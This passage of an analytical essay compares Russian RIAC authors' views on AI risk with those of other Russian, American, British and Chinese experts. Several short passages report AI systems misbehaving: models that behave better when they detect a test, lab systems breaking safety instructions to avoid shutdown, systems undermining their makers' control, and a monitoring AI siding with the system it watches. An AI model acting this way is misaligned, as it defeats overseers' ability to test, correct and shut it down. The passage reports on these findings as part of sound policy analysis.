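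Stefanovich also expected AI to strengthen strategic stability by making missiles more accurate, more likely to survive an attack and better able to get past defences. He followed the Russian Foreign Ministry's view that stability rests on an assured ability to retaliate. An American planner could fear that the same accurate missiles would be better for a first strike. Stefanovich knew that new weapons feed such fears, but he saw little prospect of external restrictions and recommended regular talks.

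He said almost nothing about the possibility that an early-warning system might be wrong. Sheftelovich had explained in RIAC's own working paper why it is hard to make such a system reliable. Machine learning usually needs examples that people have labelled, and it works badly on anything that fits none of the known classes. Because a massive nuclear attack has never happened, a network would have to learn from simulations and then recognise a real attack within minutes.

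### How Stefanovich fits into Russian writing

Oleg Shakirov, a Russian foreign-policy researcher, surveyed the Russian literature in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), a bibliography for the European Leadership Network, a pan-European security organisation. He found two groups of experts who only occasionally overlap. One writes in military journals about equipment, early warning and command, and the other writes in international relations journals about strategic stability and arms control. Stefanovich connects the two fields by using engineering papers from the missile forces to discuss relations between nuclear powers.

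The military authors tend to be keen on the technology. Vasily Burenok, the head of a Russian military research institute, called AI one of the main directions of scientific and technological progress, in a passage that Shakirov quotes. The bibliography also contains, word for word, a sentence from Stefanovich's article about the network that predicts wear. Because RIAC's article is part of the evidence for "Russian thinking", any agreement between it and the bibliography is not independent confirmation.

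Alice Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), which draws on Shakirov's work, reports general agreement among Russian authors that people should always have a central role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Saltini found very little open Russian discussion of command and control, and her table of possible uses cites only experts for Russia, not official sources. Stefanovich's assurance about Perimeter is therefore hard to check.

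Officers might also trust machines less than he feared. In exercises that the European Leadership Network ran for the project, many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for both early warning and data analysis. However, younger participants were more willing to trust AI, and Saltini concluded that leaders are more likely to accept its advice when it matches what they already believe. The participants knew they faced no real attack, so the results are only suggestive. Still, they point to the danger that AI might make an aggressive leader more confident without persuading a cautious one to wait.

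By 2025 Stefanovich was less optimistic. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025), an article for the journal Russia in Global Affairs, he argued that disruptive technologies cannot be classed as strictly stabilising or destabilising, because much depends on how states use them. He wanted states to be more open about how their decision-support systems work. He also called American efforts to promote "meaningful human control" over AI in nuclear command "rather cynical", given that American commanders want AI in their own nuclear systems.

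This is partly unfair, because a commander can use AI to sort data and still leave the launch decision to a person. But Stefanovich had warned six years earlier that this person might merely repeat the machine's view. He cited Lavender, the software Israel used to designate targets in Gaza, as an example of people approving what a machine suggests.

Armed forces have meanwhile kept adopting AI. SIPRI (2025) reported that all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military AI. Russia's most visible effort is in drones. In 2025 its military began systematically collecting data on unmanned operations and strike results, according to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. At a Moscow seminar in April 2026, the diplomatic scholar Vadim Kozyulin called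 AI "merely a tool" and said that responsibility for killing lies solely with humans (PIR Center, 2026), a view that may settle who is to blame for an accident but doesn't make one less likely.

### Pashentsev's three levels

Evgeny Pashentsev's malicious use of AI requires neither a war nor an arms race, only somebody who wants to do harm. Pashentsev sorts the threats to psychological security into three levels:

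| Level | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Spread a distorted picture of AI for the benefit of "antisocial groups" | Horror stories that robots will soon force everyone out of work |
| Second | Use AI to do harm, without mainly targeting people's minds | A cyberattack on vulnerable infrastructure |
| Third | Use AI mainly to cause psychological damage | Fake videos of poll workers dumping ballots on election day |

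The fake videos come from a New York exercise in which former American officials, civil society leaders and technology executives rehearsed for the 2024 election. Pashentsev found it alarming that a few deepfakes might upset the politics of one of the two leading nuclear powers. He ranks the third level highest because anyone who reliably controlled an enemy's mind would need the other two only as support. He also thinks the tools are cheap. A researcher built CounterCloud, a system that writes and spreads disinformation automatically, for less than $400 a month.

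Producing disinformation cheaply does not give anyone control over a population, though. CounterCloud reportedly produced convincing material 90% of the time, but its maker had not released it, so nobody knew whether it would change anyone's behaviour. Pashentsev also overstates his historical example when he writes that manipulation of the public secured Hitler's victory in the 1933 election. The Nazis won about 44% of the vote that March, when Hitler was already chancellor and storm troopers were attacking his opponents, so the result owed much to violence. Pashentsev is more persuasive when he writes that technology strengthens existing conflicts in a divided society, and that deepfake detection tools won't help if people distrust the government that supplies them.

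The first level is unusual because the danger comes from what people believe about AI, not from anything AI does. Pashentsev thinks that exaggerated fear can slow useful technology and cause social conflict, and that inflated hopes can end in a market crash. He doesn't rule out ultra-radical movements for and against AI, and he thinks new religious beliefs in a superintelligence may eventually produce militant sects.

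He does not say whether public warnings about human extinction belong at this level. Honest warnings probably do not, because he defines the threat as deliberate distortion and writes about existential risks too. But he offers no test for telling honest alarm from exaggeration, which is difficult even in his own example. He treats the claim that AI will soon take everyone's job as a horror story, yet he warns that unemployment caused by AI could destabilise societies in the medium term. These claims differ in timing and degree, and sincere experts disagree about both.

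A government that adopted Pashentsev's scheme could therefore treat a sincere warning as a psychological attack, especially if it came from a foreign company, and be slower to notice if the warning was right. Pashentsev partly guards against this error by writing that psychological warfare can make people underestimate a threat as well as overestimate it.

### American policy and technological sovereignty

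Pashentsev shows his suspicion of the United States most clearly when he discusses President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and to share the results of their safety tests. It was based on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Pashentsev wrote of the "obvious militarization of AI in the United States" and concluded that the order practically put the leading developers under strict state control, which is almost exactly what Karelov had called AI nationalisation.

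He had some grounds for the charge, given the law that Biden chose, but a duty to report is much less than control. Pashentsev also wrote that the order covered practically all branches of AI because the technology has both civilian and military uses, although the passage he quoted applies only to models that pose a serious risk. Anton Kolonin had asked in 2018 for governments to be able to audit algorithms, and an auditor would want to see test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it no longer supports Pashentsev's case. Stefanovich's evidence is more durable because he cites a contract under which the American company Anduril will process data from military satellites.

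Pashentsev also objected to a rule the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, which would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained the most powerful models. He feared that the rule's vague reference to "malign activity" could end up cutting all foreigners off from American computing power.

His answer is technological sovereignty for the BRICS countries. He argues that a model's owner can adapt its content to the culture, age and profession of the people it is meant to influence, so a country that depends on foreign AI exposes its citizens to manipulation from abroad. The worry is reasonable, but technological sovereignty would not stop a government from using a home-built model to manipulate its own citizens.

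It may also feed the race that Karelov feared. If every large state wants its own advanced AI, more governments will have national programmes to protect and fewer researchers will work across borders. Ignatov and Kerimi (2025), in *Russia’s securitised approach to AI sovereignty*, write that Russia aims to become a global leader in AI, a much bigger goal than independence from foreign suppliers. How much this matters depends on the country. A national model that lags years behind the best would hardly make the United States speed up, but a Chinese model close to the best would.

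Sovereignty may be out of reach for many states. Karelov thought in 2018 that entanglement had almost abolished it, even for the United States. Russia has also lost some of its entrepreneurs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives the example of Plata, a digital bank in Latin America whose founders all came from the Russian bank Tinkoff, and argues that such companies prefer countries where institutions restrain governments and elites. Kolonin's international audits would address Pashentsev's fear of foreign manipulation more directly, and would not require each country to build everything itself. But they would need trust between states, which all these authors think is disappearing.

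## How RIAC authors compare with other Russian, American, British and Chinese experts

RIAC's authors are fairly typical of Russian experts in fearing rival states and human misuse more than AI itself. But some Russians outside RIAC take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. In the United States, Britain and China, influential people now treat it as a practical problem, and researchers there are working on it.

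| Group | Can AI itself cause the catastrophe? | Whom do they fear most? | Main remedy | Technical safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIAC authors | Divided | Rival states, manipulators | Talks, audits, sovereignty | Almost none on alignment |
| Other Russian experts | Divided, many sceptical | Rival states, hackers, foreign companies | Safer systems, no slowdown | Mostly software security |
| United States | Sharply divided | AI itself, China or the AI companies | From a pause to faster development | The most, much of it in companies |
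| Britain | Yes, according to the government | AI that improves itself, malicious users | Testing and an international compact | A state institute |
| China | Yes, in official and scientific texts | Uncontrolled AI, American dominance | State standards, UN cooperation | Growing |

The comparison is imperfect because the British evidence comes from the government, while much of the American evidence comes from companies and their critics.

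### Russian experts outside RIAC

Yulia Tseshkovskaya's talk on hidden self-improvement comes closest to the Western argument about loss of control. According to PIR Center, she also warned that a superintelligence might misread the goals people gave it, and that a system might form intermediate goals that conflict with human values. She said nobody has solved alignment. She divided safety work into specification (stating the goals correctly), robustness (withstanding errors and interference) and assurance (keeping people able to oversee the system and step in), the same scheme that researchers at the AI company DeepMind published in 2018.

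A student asked her whether several AI agents could restrain one another. She replied with Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that people might miss one agent's hidden aims while the other agents noticed them and cooperated with it.

The following September, Gennady Krasnikov proposed much the same arrangement as the student. Krasnikov heads the Russian Academy of Sciences, one of RIAC's founders. He told the state news agency RIA Novosti that nobody can stop AI's development and that AI will become harder to control, so a second AI should control the first, perhaps with a third added for safety. The idea is reasonable, and Western researchers also use AI systems to monitor other AIs. But they study whether the monitor might side with the system it watches, a problem Krasnikov did not mention.

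Natalia Pomozova and Nikolay Litvak, two Moscow professors, sound far more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* (2025), they write that AGI subjugates or eliminates humanity "only in the most catastrophic speculations". They seem less doubtful that AI could disobey people. They call the possibility that AI will escape human control frightening, and they argue that nobody can guarantee that military AI will obey its commanders until researchers can see how such systems reach their decisions.

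Like Sergey Karelov at RIAC, they write mainly about rivalry between states. They propose "ethical coalitions" of countries with similar values, which could agree on common rules for AI. Such a coalition would probably be easy to form, but it would leave out the rivals whose systems its members feared most.

In *Scientists for the Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Maria Sokolova of the Institute for US and Canadian Studies in Moscow examines how Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and his colleagues Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever came to warn about AI, and why Yann LeCun disagrees. She argues that researchers have had to clash with technology corporations to tell the public about the risks. She cites Evgeny Pashentsev's RIAC article, but while he suspects that companies adjust their warnings to suit their investors, she focuses on researchers whose warnings go against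 their employers' interests.

Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI at ITMO University in St Petersburg, is closer to Pashentsev. He told the state broadcaster RT in December 2026 that fears of losing control are completely unfounded, because even a self-improving AI has no self-awareness and does not set its own goals. He thought developers who call for a slowdown are probably trying to get ahead of competitors and reduce the number of laboratories that can meet the rules. Large companies could benefit from rules that only they can afford to follow, but this motive can't explain why scientists with no company to protect give the same warning.

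Kugaevskikh was one of several specialists whom Russian media asked about AI that autumn, after American company heads called for slower development. Vyacheslav Beresnev, who directs an association of AI laboratories, told RT in September that machines would not rise up and that the main risk was the use of AI as a weapon in cyberwar. Andrei Masalovich told the weekly Argumenty i Fakty that AI built on present algorithms would not threaten to destroy humanity for at least ten years. His claim is more limited than Kugaevskikh's and does not cover new algorithms or what might happen after ten years.

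Others were more worried. RT reported in October that Sergei Kuznetsov, who heads a department of data analysis and AI at the Higher School of Economics, called the threats real and said neural networks had already behaved in ways their developers did not expect. Igor Bederov, a cybersecurity specialist, responded to an American warning of human extinction by telling RT that people must be able to intervene in an AI's work.

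Even the worried experts showed little support for slowing AI development. Alexander Kononov, a futurologist at the Institute for Systems Analysis, told RT that people should make AI safer instead of holding it back. Journalists chose and edited these short comments, so we can't tell from them how common each opinion is, but they do show that state media will publish both alarm and scepticism.

Vadim Kozyulin of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy doubts that states will create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. RT reported his reasons on 5 October: advanced projects may be secret, AI has very many users and spreads quickly, and the same software can serve civilian and military purposes inside many other systems. He considers verification almost technically impossible.

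This argument, like Dmitry Sheftelovich's similar one about code, is weaker for the largest models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to estimates in a 2026 report by a UN scientific panel. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most of that computing power, though each would still have to let in the other's inspectors.

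The European Leadership Network found that some Russian specialists on nuclear forces feared a more immediate danger, attacks on those forces by drones that use AI. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to destroy or damage Russian strategic bombers at several airfields, so this danger no longer seems remote. The danger helps explain why a Russian military expert might put superintelligence low on a list of threats.

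Technical safety work in Russia appears to be mainly about security. Since 2021 the Institute for System Programming in Moscow has had a centre for "trusted" AI, which looks for weaknesses in machine-learning software and ways to protect models from attack. This matches Krasnikov's concern about vulnerable software frameworks. Such work would help stop outsiders from corrupting a system, but it would not solve the problem Sheftelovich raises, of an AI system that has the wrong goal.

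### Russian officials

Russian officials have spoken of existential risk from AI, mostly to criticise rivalry over it. Dmitry Polyansky, then Russia's first deputy representative to the UN, told the Security Council in September 2025 that a race to outpace geopolitical rivals in a technology "not yet fully known or controllable" might endanger humanity, as the arms race had. TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity* adds that he thought it too early for the council to take up AI and preferred to discuss its military side in other UN groups. Like Karelov, Polyansky warned that the race makes the technology more dangerous.

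In October 2026 Alexander Alimov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, objected to President Donald Trump's announcement that Washington would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a term Trump thought made the technology sound unreal. Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Alimov called the change a departure from the principle that people should keep control of significant decisions, and part of an American bid for dominance. He was objecting to a label for all AI, so his remark doesn't show what he thinks about systems far more capable than people.

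Neither official proposed that Russia slow down, and Moscow has stayed in the AI race it says it fears. Pomozova and Litvak quote Russia's national AI strategy, under which ethical norms "should not hinder the pace" of development. They also report that President Vladimir Putin responded to calls for a moratorium in 2023 by saying it was impossible to prohibit technological development and offering Russia as a favourable place for bold experiments.

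### The United States

Fear of a rival's AI also exists outside Russia. Nadibaidze and Miotto (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability*, compared how American decision-makers spoke about military AI from 2014 to 2023 with how Russian ones did from 2017 to 2023. They argued that AI's effect on strategic stability depends both on what the technology can do and on what governments believe about it and about each other's intentions.

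They found that each side presented the other's AI as a threat, and that this fed a cycle of misperception. They thought confidence-building measures might interrupt the cycle, but that improvement was unlikely after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They studied official statements on military matters, in which rivals are bound to appear often, so we can't infer from their findings how either government ranks the threat from China, Russia or the United States against the threat from an AI that escapes control.

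American experts disagree about loss of control more openly than Russians do. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned that AI could cause human extinction in less than ten years. Company leaders are also worried. RT reported in December 2026 that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had announced a six-week pause in developing AI models and called for more progress on alignment. It also quoted OpenAI as arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it was far beyond our understanding. The pause is hard to reconcile with the view that these warnings are merely advertising, although six weeks costs a company much less than a longer pause would.

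Other Americans put nearer harms first. When the 2023 open letter called for a pause in training, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter distracted from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly enough for people to adapt and keep control. Like Pashentsev, these critics focus on the people behind AI. But he is mainly concerned with hostile states and political manipulators, while Gebru and Bender blame the companies that build the systems.

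The Trump administration, by contrast, gives priority to competition. When the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the American representative objected that the UN should not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition, according to the UN. A RIAC author who describes American policy as a race for dominance is therefore describing part of it accurately, but it would be wrong to assume that American researchers who fear loss of control also want such a race.

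### Britain

Of the governments compared here, Britain's most clearly treats loss of control over AI as a problem for the state. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

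Burnham and Alimov both appeal to human control but mean different things by it. Alimov accused another state of abandoning a principle, while Burnham worried about what the technology might do regardless of who owned it. Burnham gave international principles priority over a British law, so the compact could still turn out to be only a statement of good intentions.

The government's AI Security Institute also tests leading models, and in 2025 it began a £15 million fund for alignment research. In the cybersecurity incident described earlier, newer models attacked less often, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better only during it, so the lower attack rate is less reassuring than it looks. RIAC's articles contain no comparable evidence.

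Britain has not always emphasised loss of control. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it emphasised cyberattacks, crime and the use of AI to help develop chemical and biological weapons. These are mostly the kinds of risk Pashentsev writes about.

### China

China is the most useful comparison for Russia, because both governments resent American dominance in AI and want to depend less on foreign technology. Yet Chinese institutions write explicitly about losing control of AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, lists preventing loss of control among its principles. The first version, released a year earlier, warned that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

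Chinese scientists have gone further in a joint statement with Western ones. Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed it in Shanghai in July 2025, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western researchers. The signatories warned that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They wanted developers to show that systems were safe before deploying them, and governments to agree on limits that others could verify. The organisers invite people who care about the subject, so the Chinese signatories, like RIAC's authors, are not a random sample of their country's experts.

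Chinese experts have done technical work on AI risk as well as making statements about it. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, together with tests for deception, self-replication and other dangerous behaviour.

Besides loss of control, China is concerned about capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI expertise. Its representative at the UN asked the scientific panel to make this a "core issue". Pomozova and Litvak interpret the Chinese Foreign Ministry's 2022 call for "controllable" AI as a bid for global leadership in AI ethics. They may be partly right, but a government can seek influence through a warning and still believe it. China's example shows that rivalry with the United States doesn't by itself make experts or officials ignore loss of control.

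### Russia on the international panels

Russia has no member on the expert advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio chairs. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, the panel consists of representatives from the 30 nations invited to the 2023 British AI Safety Summit, along with the UN, the OECD and the European Union. Britain did not invite Russia to that summit. China, India, Brazil and Ukraine all have places on the panel. Because the panel gives only technical feedback and endorses no policy, Russia has mainly lost contact with other experts, rather than a vote.

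IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists one expert from Russia and two each from China and the United States among the 40 proposed for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained and complained that the Russian nominee had close links with state institutions, including a managerial post at a leading state-owned bank.

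The panel takes a much firmer view of loss of control than most RIAC authors do. It wrote in its preliminary report that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that systems in laboratory tests had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members serve in a personal capacity, so this isn't a Russian position, but at least one Russian expert now belongs to a body that has examined this evidence.

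### Explanations for the differences

Russia's technological lag is the most obvious explanation. Pomozova and Litvak cite 2023 rankings that put Russia 38th for governments' readiness to use AI and 39th for AI research. According to Inside Telecom's *Russia Will Boost AI Clout Despite West's Sanctions*, Alexander Vedyakhin of Sberbank, a state-owned bank that develops AI, put the lag behind the United States and China at only six to nine months on a range of measures, though he has an obvious interest in a low estimate. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes Russian systems such as Sberbank's GigaChat as niche products, used particularly by the state.

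A country that is behind in AI may well worry more about catching up than about machines it can't yet build. But the lag can't fully explain the dislike of a slowdown, because Russia could benefit from a pause that held back the Americans and Chinese while its own developers caught up. Russian experts who reject a pause presumably doubt that the leaders in AI would keep to it or, like Kugaevskikh, suspect that the leaders would write the rules to exclude others.

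Russia's lack of leading AI developers is probably a better explanation. Researchers who train the strongest models can see them cheat or deceive, and they have colleagues who study such failures full-time. The United States and China make nearly all the leading general-purpose models, and Britain has Google DeepMind in London and a state institute with access to models from several companies. Russian experts mostly learn about dangerous behaviour from foreign reports. Tseshkovskaya, however, told the seminar that Russian developers do discuss regulation, but mainly in closed expert circles such as the AI Alliance, an industry group. If she is right, public articles understate how much these developers worry, though they may not be discussing superintelligence.

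Isolation since 2022 has reduced contacts, and some AI developers emigrated, although Vedyakhin said that people were returning. Yet Russians can still join some international discussions. Anna Abramova, who directs the AI centre at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university, took part in an open meeting on the UN panel's launch in March 2026, according to the MGIMO AI Centre's *Anna Abramova Took Part in a UN Open Meeting*. More importantly, RIAC's working paper was already mostly about rivalry between states in 2018, when its authors could meet Western researchers freely. Isolation therefore did not create that emphasis, though it may have helped maintain it.

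RIAC's foreign-policy remit explains its choice of subjects well, because an editor who wants advice for diplomats will commission more about arms races than about training methods. But PIR Center also specialises in international security, and it gave Tseshkovskaya a platform to discuss alignment. RIAC's remit also can't explain why Kugaevskikh, a software specialist who doesn't need to write for diplomats, shares Pashentsev's belief that AI is only a tool until it has a mind of its own.
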